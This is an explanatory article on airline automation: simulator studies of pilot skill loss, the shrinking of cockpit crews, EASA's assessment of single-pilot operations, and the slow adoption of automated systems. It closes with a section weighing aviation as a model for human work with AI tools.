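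The pilots flew fairly well by hand. On the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 4 of 48 cases with the autopilot on, 11 when flying by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, and 7 when flying by hand with neither. These differences were not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

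Pilots did worst with partial automation. During the climb away from an abandoned approach, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds while using the flight director and autothrottle, and 2 of 32 without them. The researchers had also seen slight signs of this during the arrival, and suspected that some pilots did not fully understand how the autothrottle behaved with the autopilot off.

They then took away the navigation computer and its map and asked the pilots to find their way with radio beacons and paper charts, as all of them had learned to do in training.

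| Task | Pilots who made a significant error, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tuning a beacon | 1 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 |
| Descending to an assigned height | 4 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 |
| Staying above the minimum height | 3 |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning it | 6 |

Only one pilot made none of these errors. Nearly all the pilots could still work the radios, and their mistakes came from not checking the chart, not working out where they were or not preparing for the next step. Those who missed an assigned altitude were off by an average of 4,700 feet, in most cases after reading the instruction aloud.

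The researchers also switched off the alerts that normally tell the crew about instrument faults. With a faulty altimeter, 12 of the 16 pilots followed the wrong reading until they were more than 300 feet off, although other altimeters were correct. Then the researchers blocked the speed probes, as ice probably had on Air France 447, and 15 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the warning. Eight of them set it off between 4 and 13 times. At the first warning, 14 pilots correctly lowered the nose, but only five added power. Pilots who reported practising puzzling instrument faults in regular training did no better than the rest.

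An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent when they flew by hand without the flight director. The pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with a sample of 16 the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.8. It is also unclear whether pilots lose navigation skill because they stop following the route, or stop following it because they find navigation hard.

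Mengelkoch and colleagues had found a similar difference in 1971, when they trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots had retained their hand control well, but their memory for procedures had faded. US rules let pilots go longer without practice for flying by sight than for flying on instruments, which relies more on remembering procedures.

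Casner's and Haslbeck's results differ partly because Casner's team counted errors large enough to matter in operation, while Haslbeck's measured small departures from the beam. Hand flying seems to get rougher without practice but often stays within the limits, whereas a lapse in thinking can put an aircraft thousands of feet from where it should be.

*Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a 2024 report for the FAA by Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, examined the effects of time away from flying. The researchers tested 24 pilots on a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Eight were current, eight had last flown the type 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight had been away for 12 to 24 months. Knowledge of the autopilot and the flight management system faded more than knowledge of the flight controls and engines. Pilots who stop flying may therefore forget how the automation works before they forget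 the older knowledge it was supposed to make less important.

Half of the 24 pilots had difficulty programming or checking a holding pattern, and those who were current had as much trouble as those who had been away from flying. Pilots also sometimes believed they had done things that the recordings showed they had not. The study had only four pilots of each aircraft type in each group, too few to measure a rate of decline.

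### What the experiments leave out

These studies examine how pilots perform once automation is gone, so they cannot measure the errors it prevents. Two early experiments that Bainbridge described compared flying with and without automation, and it helped most when the crew had too much to do. In the first, people did better by hand when they had a single thing to control, but better with the autopilot when they had many tasks in a cockpit simulator. In the other, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply in bad weather, apparently because the autopilot was dealing with it, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency.

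Automation contributes to accidents less often than its critics might expect. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, studied 76 accidents and serious incidents during approach and landing between 1984 and 1997. Poor interaction between the crew and the automatic systems contributed to about 15 of them (20 per cent).

Accident rates also put an upper limit on the harm from skill loss. Fly-by-wire airliners had about 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights over the last ten years, by Airbus's count, so better hand flying could have prevented no more than that even if lost skill had caused every one. That rate is less than half the drop in fatal accidents per million flights from the previous generation of airliners, though automation does not account for all of that drop.

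The simulator results could overstate or understate how well pilots would perform on a real flight. Casner's pilots were volunteers, who may be better than average, and pilots in an experiment expect something to go wrong. On an ordinary night flight they would be more surprised and more afraid. But the copilot in the simulator had been told not to point out errors or suggest solutions, which a real copilot would do.

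### Getting practice on real flights

In January 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert urging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. That September a working group of regulators, manufacturers and airlines reviewed accidents, incident reports and observations of normal flights, and reported that pilots sometimes relied too much on automated systems and were reluctant to intervene. Its first recommendation was to improve manual flying skills. Since 2019 US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand at low speed and without reliable airspeed readings, and to recover from a full stall. A 2022 FAA circular treats hand flying and the use of automation as parts of one job, managing the aircraft's path and energy.

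Some researchers doubt that more training and procedures are enough. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applied Bainbridge's argument to her own profession. Human factors specialists use training, procedures, design and automation to control human variability, but few of those remedies would work unless people adapted them to circumstances. The crews who lost their speed readings in incidents before Air France 447 are a fair example, since they kept control, apparently without following the official procedure.

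Practising hand flying on passenger flights carries risks. Pilots told Ebbatson they were in a "catch 22" because switching off the automation added to their workload and risked taking them outside the airline's limits, while leaving it on eroded their skill. The A321 at East Midlands hit its tail on a day when the crew had chosen to fly by hand because the weather was good. Haslbeck and Hoermann proposed letting long-haul pilots also fly short-haul, or move between the two more often, which would give them more landings without extra risk on each one.

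Casner's team thought computer-based simulators might be enough to maintain pilots' thinking skills. They also suggested that pilots monitor the automation more actively, but doubted whether people could get much better at watching a system that seldom fails.

Airlines now record data from every flight and flag any that leave set limits. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reported that pilots avoid hand flying for fear of being flagged. It also described an analysis at one large airline, in which 30 per cent of pilots used the rudder excessively, pushing it back and forth, after disconnecting the autopilot on the approach. Most pilots surveyed thought simulator sessions were not enough and that they needed practice on ordinary flights.

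## Cockpit crews from five people to two, and the proposal for one

Airlines removed three people from the cockpit over the same decades in which pilots lost practice at hand flying. Around 1950 a long-range airliner could carry a captain, a copilot, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. By the early 1980s manufacturers were designing long-range airliners for a cockpit crew of two.

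| Job | Main work around 1950 | What replaced the person | When most large Western airlines dropped the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Sending position reports and receiving weather, often in Morse code | Clearer voice radio, used by the pilots | 1950s |
| Navigator | Working out position over oceans and deserts | Doppler radar, then inertial navigation | 1960s and early 1970s |
| Flight engineer | Managing engines, fuel, electricity, hydraulics and cabin pressure | Automated systems and central warning displays | From the 1980s, as older aircraft retired |

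Radio operators used Morse code because a trained listener can pick out a tone through static that drowns out speech. Better transmitters and more ground stations made voice radio dependable enough for the pilots to use it themselves. Selective calling let a ground station call one aircraft by sending coded tones that rang a chime only in that cockpit.

Navigators measured the height of stars with a sextant, took bearings from radio stations, and used speed, heading and time to estimate their position between fixes. The wind was the main difficulty, as it had been for the automatic C-54. Doppler radar measured its effect by sending beams down to the surface in several directions. Echoes from the surface ahead came back at a higher frequency because the aircraft was flying towards it, and the size of the shift gave the speed over the ground. A difference between the left and right echoes showed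 sideways drift. But the equipment still relied on a compass. Over 1,800 nautical miles, a compass error of half a degree puts the aircraft 16 nautical miles to one side.

Inertial navigation calculated position from the aircraft's own accelerations, without a compass or radio signal, but it needed very accurate gyroscopes to keep its sensors level. One degree of arc on the Earth's surface is 60 nautical miles, so a gyroscope that drifts by 0.01 degrees an hour adds an error of about 0.6 nautical miles an hour. The autopilot gyroscopes of the 1940s could drift by 10 degrees an hour, which would have added 600 nautical miles an hour. Airlines began using inertial sets widely around 1970, when the Boeing 747 entered service.

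The flight engineer sat behind the pilots at a panel of dials and switches. On a piston-engined airliner he adjusted the fuel mixture and cooling of four engines, each with 18 or more cylinders, and watched for signs of failure. Jet engines removed much of this work because they have no propellers, spark plugs or mixture controls. Designers later automated the fuel, electrical and pressurisation systems, but the job lasted for another generation.

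### Who should sit in the third seat

Pan American put flight engineers on its flying boats in 1935 to make repairs at remote stops, according to the chronology in McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf's *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (1981). Airlines flying within the United States needed them less, and after the war they converted their military C-54s for crews of two. Then a series of accidents to four-engined aircraft led President Truman to appoint a board of inquiry. In 1948 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which made the safety rules, required a flight engineer on every transport certified at more than 80,000 pounds. The pilots' union and the engineers had asked for a third crew member, while most manufacturers had opposed the idea.

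Weight was a crude measure of how hard an aircraft was to operate, but the rule based on it required a third seat in the Boeing 707 and the Douglas DC-8, the first American jet airliners. The rule did not settle who should fill that seat. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) wanted a qualified pilot there, while the Flight Engineers' International Association wanted to keep it for its own members, many of whom had trained as mechanics. Engineers struck Eastern Air Lines over the issue late in 1958, and several airlines ended up flying their first jets with four people, three pilots and an engineer.

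In 1961 the National Mediation Board ruled for the pilots in a dispute at United Air Lines. Engineers at other airlines walked out, and President Kennedy appointed a commission led by the law professor Nathan Feinsinger. It recommended a crew of three and protection for the engineers already in the job. Engineers at Eastern Air Lines struck again in 1962, and the airline replaced them with pilots.

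The next argument was over whether to have a third seat. In 1965 the FAA dropped the weight rule and began judging each new type by its workload. It certified the Douglas DC-9 for a crew of two that year and the Boeing 737 for two in 1967. According to Air Line Pilot (2022), ALPA's magazine, Boeing required three people on the first 737s, but the 1981 chronology attributes the third person to agreements between airlines and unions. United tried both crew sizes, and in 1970 arbitrators ruled that its 737s would carry a third person for the length of the next contract. Three smaller airlines followed. Pilots at one of these, Wien Air Alaska, went on strike in 1977 when the company decided to remove the third person, and a presidential board settled the dispute in 1979. United and Western were then the only US airlines flying the 737 with three.

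Airlines commonly employ about five crews for each short-haul jet, to cover long operating days, leave and training. By that rule of thumb, an airline with 50 jets would need about 250 people to fill a third cockpit seat.

### The task force of 1981

In August 1980 the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a stretched DC-9 with a digital autopilot, for two pilots. Boeing and Airbus were planning two-person cockpits for the larger 757, 767 and A310. The pilots' union, ALPA, objected, and the White House agreed to an inquiry as part of a deal that averted a walkout on 2 March 1981, as The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981) reported. President Reagan gave the task force 120 days to decide whether two people could fly the new jets safely. Its members were John McLucas, a former FAA head, Fred Drinkwater of NASA and Lieutenant General Howard Leaf of the Air Force.

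They held ten days of hearings, rode in cockpits on dozens of flights, and compiled their own record of 230 accidents to US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Accident investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accident rate, 1971 to 1980 | Crews of two | Crews of three |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
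| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747 accounted for most of it. The last row favours crews of three because their flights were about twice as long. Most accidents happen near airports, so longer flights add many hours but little risk. McLucas and colleagues reasonably preferred to count departures.

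They found the two safety records "statistically indistinguishable" and concluded that crews of two were at least as safe. The data don't support that conclusion. The rates imply only about 23 crew-related accidents with two people and 51 with three, so the true rate for crews of two could have been anywhere from about half the rate for crews of three to nearly 40 per cent above it.

Some other evidence favoured ALPA. Two-person crews were more likely to report straying from an assigned height, although the reports were voluntary. When three-person crews noticed a near-collision in time to act, the third person saw the other aircraft first in 37 per cent of cases. But accident investigators had examined 12 approach and landing accidents involving three-person crews, and the third person had warned the pilot about the flight path in only two. A study by United and ALPA had found that the third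 person spotted more traffic than either pilot, but the task force gave it little weight because everyone aboard had an interest in the result.

ALPA wanted manufacturers to test each new type with both crew sizes in a full simulator. The task force refused, arguing that differences in training, personality and procedures would hide any effect of crew size. Manufacturers usually listed every task on a flight and added up the time each took, which did not measure mental effort. The task force accepted this method because nobody had a better one ready for use.

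On 2 July 1981 the members reported unanimously that a third person on the DC-9-80 "would not be justified in the interest of safety". They added that two people could potentially fly the 757, 767 and A310 safely too, and that an aircraft's size was no reason for a larger crew. They also noticed that pilots who flew in crews of three tended to doubt crews of two, while those in crews of two did not.

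Later experience supports them. The fly-by-wire airliners with the lowest accident rates have all flown with two pilots at the controls, but they differ from the jets of the 1970s in so many other ways that their accident rates cannot show what effect removing the flight engineer had.

### The Boeing 767 and its screens

Boeing had planned to deliver the first 767s with three cockpit seats. Airlines wanted two, to save wages and to let the same pilots fly both the 767 and the 757, according to Hamilton (2026) on the aviation site Leeham News. Boeing already had 767s on the assembly line when the task force reported, and it converted about 30 aircraft to two seats before delivering them. The type entered service with United in September 1982. The Australian airline Ansett, under pressure from its unions, took its 767s with three seats.

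In the 767's cockpit, cathode-ray screens replaced many of the dials. On an older jet the flight engineer had to scan his panel to notice one wrong reading among dozens. In the 767 a computer compared the readings with their limits and displayed a message on a central screen when one was wrong, in red for a warning that needed immediate action and in amber for a caution, so the pilots could ignore systems that were working normally. The remaining system switches went on an overhead panel within reach of both pilots.

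The flight management system took over planning that pilots, navigators and engineers had done with charts and tables. It holds a database of airports, beacons and routes, which airlines update every 28 days. The crew enter the route, the aircraft's weight and the expected winds. In flight, the system uses measured distances from radio beacons to correct the slow drift in the inertial position. It then compares the corrected position with the route and, as an outer loop, sends steering commands to the autopilot.

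The system also chooses heights and speeds. From 35,000 feet an airliner needs roughly 105 nautical miles to glide down to a sea-level airport with its engines near idle. If it starts down too early, it has to fly level at low altitude, where jets burn more fuel. The system uses the aircraft's weight and the wind to calculate where to start the descent.

The airline guides the choice of speed with a cost index, the ratio of the cost of time to the cost of fuel. Suppose an hour of flight costs $1,500 in wages and maintenance, and fuel costs $0.75 a kilogram. A minute then costs as much as about 33 kilograms of fuel. Flying faster to save six minutes is worthwhile if it burns less than 200 extra kilograms.

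The 747-400 brought two-person crews to the largest airliners in 1989. Flight engineers kept working on older aircraft for years afterwards, until airlines retired those fleets.

### One pilot in the cruise

Two pilots remain the legal minimum on large airliners. In Britain the law itself requires them on any public transport aeroplane heavier than 5,700 kilograms, as *Single-pilot airline operations* points out, so a regulator could not change the number on its own.

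Manufacturers have proposed reduced-crew operation in two forms. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly during the cruise while the other sleeps, and both would be present for take-off and landing. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole trip. Travel Tomorrow reported that Airbus and the French business-jet maker Dassault applied between 2019 and 2022 to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for approval of the first form, and that it could begin in 2027 or 2028.

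The longest flights now carry three or four pilots so that two can always be at the controls while the others rest. If one pilot were allowed to fly the cruise alone, a crew of two might be enough. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes a research report that attributes much of the interest in smaller crews to the cost of pilots and the difficulty of finding and training enough of them. Airbus instead emphasises rest, and argues that pilots could organise their time in the cockpit better.

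The makers can also argue that a single pilot should be compared with two pilots who are sometimes tired. Under European rules, one pilot may already nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. In a survey for EASA, many pilots said they had fallen asleep on duty or seen a colleague do so.

EASA commissioned a study of the idea from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assumed that the legal limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same, and so expected no economic benefit. The savings depend on longer duty periods for two pilots, which regulators would have to decide on separately and which would be harder to defend as a gain in rest.

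### What the second pilot does

The study examined whether one pilot in the cruise could be as safe as two. The researchers reviewed the events a crew might face, such as a fire, a fuel leak or a sick passenger. They also ran experiments in A320 and A350 simulators in which one pilot was away from the controls for up to 150 minutes.

The second pilot's most constant job is cross-checking. When one pilot sets a new height or route, the other compares it with the instruction. Two pilots sometimes miss the same error, as both did at Strasbourg, but a pilot flying alone has no colleague to catch any lapse. During a simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose an unsuitable airport to divert to, and corrected the mistake only when the other pilot came back and they reviewed the decision together. A computer can check some predictable actions, such as a height that differs from the one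 a controller sent by data link, but the researchers found no technical or procedural substitute for cross-checking in general.

The second pilot also takes over if the first collapses. For pilots aged 55 to 65, Rutten and colleagues put the chance of sudden, complete incapacitation at about one in a million. If that is the risk per flying hour, it is a thousand times the certification target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To meet that target, the aircraft would have to detect the collapse, keep flying safely and wake the other pilot in at least 999 cases out of 1,000.

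In an experiment published in 1971, pilots took a minute and a half on average to notice that a colleague was simulating a subtle incapacitation. Cabin crew who looked in every 15 minutes would take seven and a half minutes on average to discover a sudden collapse, by which time the aircraft would have flown about 60 nautical miles. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew. Cameras can measure how long a pilot's eyelids stay closed, but the researchers found no instrument that detects every kind of impairment. A pilot may have nothing to do for long periods in the cruise, so a lack of inputs is weak evidence of impairment. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, by four physicians and scientists (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025), likewise describes the two-pilot cockpit as a main safeguard.

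Drowsiness is the more common danger. In the A320 experiment, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The lone pilot also has to keep a seat belt fastened and cannot leave for the toilet. Healthy pilots use the toilet on average a little more than every two hours, and a solo period in the experiments could last two and a half hours.

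The third job is sharing the work when something suddenly fails. One pilot can fly while the other reads the procedure and talks to controllers. A pilot woken from deep sleep thinks poorly for up to 35 minutes, so help may arrive late. Under the study's procedure, woken pilots therefore had to wait before making decisions, but most found this hard, and some called it unrealistic for a captain in an emergency. On Air France 447, the captain returned to the cockpit about 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft had already stalled.

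A loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet people can act effectively for 15 to 30 seconds, and the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the problem and put on a mask within that time.

In a small experiment, crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting. But the pilot who had been resting was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began.

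Rutten and colleagues concluded that "an equivalent level of safety" could not currently be demonstrated. They did not measure how much more dangerous one pilot would be. The manufacturers had not given them details of the monitoring and support systems under development, so the study could judge only existing cockpits. A better cockpit might change the conclusion about workload sooner than the one about cross-checking. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) made only a first attempt to identify the risks of whole flights with one pilot.

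The change from three people to two is a weak precedent for a change to one. In a crew of two, each pilot can still check the other and replace him if necessary, but a pilot flying alone would have no second pilot to do either.

### Emergency autoland

Light aircraft often fly with one pilot, who may become incapacitated. In 2020 the FAA certified the first aircraft with Garmin's Autoland, which lands the aircraft when the pilot cannot. A passenger can activate it by pressing a guarded button, or it can engage by itself if the pilot stops responding.

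It then chooses an airport based on runway length, weather, fuel and terrain. It broadcasts its intentions by radio, flies a satellite-guided approach, lands, brakes and stops the engines. Airline autoland flies an approach that a qualified crew has chosen and is monitoring, whereas the emergency system must choose the approach itself, and there may be nobody aboard who can take over.

Its first real use came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air, a twin-engined turboprop, lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The system engaged automatically, announced by radio that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. The landing showed that the equipment works outside a test programme, but the operator later said that both pilots had put on oxygen masks, remained able to fly, and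 chose to leave the system engaged.

The system also has an easier standard to meet than it would in an airliner with one pilot. Without it, a private pilot's passengers would probably crash, so a system that fails once in 100 emergencies still saves nearly all of them. If an airline relied on it to cover an emergency that happens once in a million flight hours, the same failure rate would cause one crash every 100 million hours, ten times the limit for a single cause.

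### The Citation exemptions

Some small jets are certified for one pilot, but the heavier versions of the Cessna Citation 500 series require two. From 1984 the FAA granted exemptions that let trained pilots fly these alone. It ended the policy in September 2026, which affected roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*).

The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) gives two main reasons for ending the exemptions. First, a review had found incomplete records, improper flight tests and some falsified documents. The agency had refused to extend, or had withdrawn, the exemptions of 13 of the 14 training providers in one category. Second, the agency found that among Citations flown by one pilot, the heavier ones had about twice the accident rate of the lighter ones over 18 years. The notice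 also cites two accidents in 2025, including one in May that killed six people, though investigators have not determined the cause of either.

Both groups in the accident comparison flew with one pilot, so it does not test one pilot against two. It suggests that flying alone was riskier in aircraft certified for two pilots, or that their pilots were less well prepared. The accident rate is per aircraft, so part of the difference could come from how much each group flew.

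Business-aviation and owners' groups asked the FAA to publish its data and then wait 90 days (Ryan, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*, 2026). In October its head, Bryan Bedford, agreed to keep talking and acknowledged that the decision had looked abrupt (AIN, *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion*, 2026).

### The campaign for two pilots

ALPA now opposes removing the second pilot, as it once opposed removing the third crew member. In *A Gamble with Safety* (2024), it argues against reduced crews on both passenger and cargo flights. Elsewhere it stresses the nods and gestures by which two people sitting side by side confirm that each has understood. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, took the EASA finding to the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization and questioned whether the risks of a lone pilot could ever fall to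 a tolerable level. The transport workers' federation, the ITF, announced in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* that it had joined the campaign, called "Safety Starts with 2", on behalf of cabin crew, engineers and controllers.

The unions have jobs at stake, and in 1981 ALPA also warned about workload, incapacitation and distraction in crews of two. Those fears have not come true. But the case against one pilot now rests partly on simulator tests and a study commissioned by a regulator, evidence that ALPA lacked when it argued for keeping a third crew member.

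EASA has accepted the finding. It plans to develop a "Smart Cockpit" with better workload support and alertness monitoring, and to gather experience with it on two-pilot flights before considering any smaller crew. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the agency was also moving towards specific requirements for artificial intelligence in aviation. EASA had expected to decide in 2027 whether to allow one pilot in the cruise, but it has postponed that decision to 2030, according to Aviacionline's *EASA Delays Decision on Reduced-Crew Operations to 2030*.

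## Why adoption took decades, and what the comparison with AI is worth

Airlines began using the main systems routinely 16 to 32 years after each was first demonstrated. They have never adopted the fully automatic flight demonstrated in 1947.

| Case | First demonstration | First routine airline use | Years between | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gyroscopic autopilot | 1914, near Paris | 1934, on the Boeing 247 and Douglas DC-2 | 20 | Airlines, their pilots, the US regulator |
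| Automatic landing | 1937, in Ohio | 1969, in fog, on the French Caravelle | 32 | Certifying authorities, airlines, airports |
| Steering a stored route across an ocean | 1947, on the C-54 | About 1970, with inertial navigation | 23 | Regulators, airlines |
| Digital fly-by-wire | 1972, on a NASA fighter | 1988, on the Airbus A320 | 16 | Airbus's partners and their governments, certifying authorities, the first customers |
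| Whole flight with nobody touching the controls | 1947, on the C-54 | None by 2026 | 79 so far | All of these, plus lawmakers, pilots' unions and air traffic control |

The intervals depend on what counts as the first demonstration. Sperry's stabiliser of 1914 did not hold a heading. A version that could hold one flew a Ford trimotor in 1929, only five years before airlines began using autopilots regularly. British engineers first demonstrated a complete landing system, with an automatic flare, in 1950. Counting from then shortens the wait for automatic landing from 32 years to 19. Companies therefore spent part of each interval on ordinary engineering, turning a device that had worked in favourable conditions into one that worked every day.

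### Explanations for the delay

Proving that a system almost never fails takes time, and automatic landing is the best example. Britain wanted less than one fatal accident in ten million landings, and BEA's Tridents, whose automatic flare was approved in 1965, were not approved to land in thick fog until 1972. The A320 is evidence against this explanation for slow adoption, because it was certified a year after its first flight despite a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours.

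Nobody could have proved by flying that the A320 met its target. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Air Carrier Profile*, all US airlines together flew 19.9 million hours in 2005, and at that rate they would need about 50 years to reach a billion hours. The authorities relied largely on an analysis of possible faults, a method engineers had developed for automatic landing. Agreeing on what would count as proof probably caused much of the delay in the 1960s.

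Another explanation is that automation brought little gain while a crew had to be aboard anyway. The C-54 flight supports this, since it needed nine crew instead of the usual five. BOAC's decision to drop automatic landing on the VC10 also supports it, since the pilots could land by hand on nearly every day of the year. But Airbus wanted fly-by-wire even though it removed nobody from the cockpit, because it saved weight and shortened training. A large potential saving is also not enough to ensure quick adoption. Letting one pilot fly the cruise could save airlines a great deal in wages if regulators also allowed longer duty periods, but EASA has postponed its decision to 2030.

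Some systems also needed changes on the ground. Landing in fog required better radio beams, special lighting and reserve power at each airport, and the C-54 relied on ships and a lorry. The gyroscopic autopilot and fly-by-wire needed no changes at airports, yet airlines still took 20 and 16 years to adopt them. Automatic landing took about a decade longer, which may be because of the ground equipment, but there are too few cases to be sure.

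Airliners also stay in service for decades, which explains why the flight engineer's job faded slowly. In 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' careers guide, *Airline and Commercial Pilots*, still noted that some older planes required one. But long service lives don't explain why it took so long for the first aircraft with a new system to appear, and airlines replace aircraft quickly when the gain is large enough, as they did when jets arrived. Luskin's *Employment Requirements and Changing Occupational Structure in Civil Aviation* (1964), written for the US government, records that American airlines put jets on their international routes after 1957. By 1960 jets made up almost a third of that fleet and flew two-thirds of its passenger-miles (one passenger carried one mile). One large jet could do the work of three and a half of the piston-engined DC-7s it replaced.

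Unions have delayed cuts to cockpit crews more than they have delayed new equipment. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 for two pilots in 1967, but United was still flying it with three-person crews in 1981. The French pilots' union opposed the A320, but the aircraft entered service anyway.

A 2024 Fortune commentary against dropping the second pilot criticized some large manufacturers for treating smaller crews as inevitable. Boeing 777 captain Chris Lutat, in *If You Believe the Hype, We Should All Be Looking for Work*, expects "many more decades" with two people in the cockpit. He has an interest in the outcome, but he points out that equipment failures, sick crew members and unusual emergencies happen all the time.

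There is less evidence that passengers slowed adoption. Eastern Air Transport thought it wise to reassure the public about its autopilot in the early 1930s, but none of the delays in the table was clearly caused by passengers refusing to fly.

### Pilot jobs and the growth of air travel

Autopilots did not end the pilot's job, and the number of jobs grew. According to Luskin, US airlines employed about 7,900 people in their cockpits in 1947 and 17,500 in 1960. The US Labor Department's Manpower Administration published a similar count for the 1960s, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has one for 2024. The three counts define airlines and crews slightly differently, so only the broad trend is reliable.

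| Year | Pilots, copilots and other cockpit crew | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7,900 | Luskin |
| 1960 | 17,500 | Luskin |
| 1962 | 17,971 | Manpower Administration |
| 1967 | 30,956 | Manpower Administration |
| 2024 | About 100,000 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

The growth came from air travel. Between 1949 and 1960, passenger-miles on US scheduled airlines rose to 4.4 times the 1949 level, while the number of pilots and copilots rose to 1.9 times. Passenger-miles per pilot or copilot therefore rose to 2.3 times the 1949 level.

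Autopilots do not explain that gain, because nearly every airliner carried one pilot and one copilot throughout the period. The aircraft had changed. The average number of seats went from 35 to 69 and the average speed rose by about 30 per cent, so the capacity of an aircraft in an hour's flying grew by a factor of:

(69 ÷ 35) × 1.3 = 2.6

That is more than enough to account for the whole improvement.

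The same method works for the years in which the flight engineer disappeared. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, passenger-miles rose about twentyfold from 1960 to 2005, while aircraft flying hours rose only 4.6 times. An airline needs a crew for each hour an aircraft flies, however many passengers are aboard, so larger, faster and fuller aircraft cut the crew time needed per passenger-mile by a factor of 4.3. Reducing the cockpit crew from three to two cut it by a factor of only 1.5. If every flight in 2024 had still carried a third person in the cockpit, US airlines would have employed at most about 50,000 more cockpit crew, and in practice fewer, because many smaller airliners never had a third seat.

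Automation probably offset part of this loss by attracting some passengers, since two-person crews lowered costs and landings became safer. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2000) attributes the long fall in fares mainly to better aircraft before 1978, when the government controlled prices, and to competition between airlines afterwards.

Forecasters at the time underestimated the growth. Luskin's bulletin forecast that US passenger-miles would rise by about 85 per cent between 1960 and 1970, and that the only new flight jobs would be for cabin attendants. Passenger-miles actually rose by about 270 per cent, and cockpit crews grew by 72 per cent between 1962 and 1967. The bulletin was right that jets needed fewer crews for the same traffic, but traffic grew so much that the number of crews rose anyway.

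The totals also don't show who lost out. In 1960 US scheduled airlines employed about 3,500 flight engineers and 400 navigators. Airlines no longer need navigators, and new airliners don't need flight engineers.

### Aviation as a model for working with AI

Several writers on AI use this history, and most begin with the pilots, who stayed in the cockpit. The Open University Business School's *Flight Deck to Desktop* compares office workers using generative AI with airline crews, which fell from four people on an early VC10 to two on later aircraft. It concludes that automation "does not make humans obsolete" but changes their work, although the smaller crews no longer included a flight engineer or a navigator.

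Its example from the consulting firm McKinsey fits the cockpit better. By 2025 more than 70 per cent of the firm's 45,000 staff were using its chatbot, and typical users reported spending about 30 per cent less time on research. But junior consultants passed on false facts, and checking used up the time senior staff had saved, until the firm assigned a dedicated group to supervise the chatbot's output.

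Two Microsoft researchers draw design lessons from aviation. Sellen and Horvitz (2023), in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, start from Bainbridge's paper and apply its warnings about poor vigilance, sudden takeovers and lost skill to AI, along with the danger of trusting the machine too much. The researchers recommend that AI systems:

- leave people with part of the work and a clear final say;
- show how confident they are in each answer;
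- teach new users with examples of wrong output as well as right.

They also suggest that in some tasks the machine should monitor the person, as a spelling checker does.

Aviation's safety record supports that last suggestion best. Ground proximity warnings and the A320's protections both intervene only near a limit and otherwise let the pilot fly, and the kinds of accident they address became much rarer. The record is less clear on whether the human should have the final say. An A320 in normal law overrules its pilot at the limits, and accident rates have not shown whether Airbus or Boeing made the better choice.

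The co-pilot metaphor also has a weakness. Sellen and Horvitz want the AI to be subordinate, but a good co-pilot disagrees when necessary. Their paper itself cites the 1977 collision at Tenerife, where junior crew members were reluctant to challenge a captain.

*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) also calls aviation a relevant parallel, because pilots' hand-flying and troubleshooting skills weakened without practice. Casner's experiment with Boeing 747 pilots suggests that troubleshooting is the greater worry, since their hand flying held up fairly well.

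In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), the economist David Autor and the Google executive James Manyika use the cockpit to distinguish automation tools from collaboration tools. They describe the autopilot of Air France 447 as a good automation tool that gave the pilots no useful help when it disconnected. Their example of a collaboration tool is the head-up display. The pilot keeps flying and so stays in practice, and there is no sudden handover if the display fails. They report that airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tyres with head-up displays than with automatic landing, but crews often use the two methods in different weather, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

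They also argue that "imperfect automation is not a first step toward perfect automation", comparing it to jumping halfway across a canyon. The Trident is a counterexample. In 1965 its autopilot did only part of the landing. Ten years later the same type was landing itself in fog too thick for any pilot to land by eye. Each stage was useful, and at each one the weather limits left the crew a safe option if the equipment failed.

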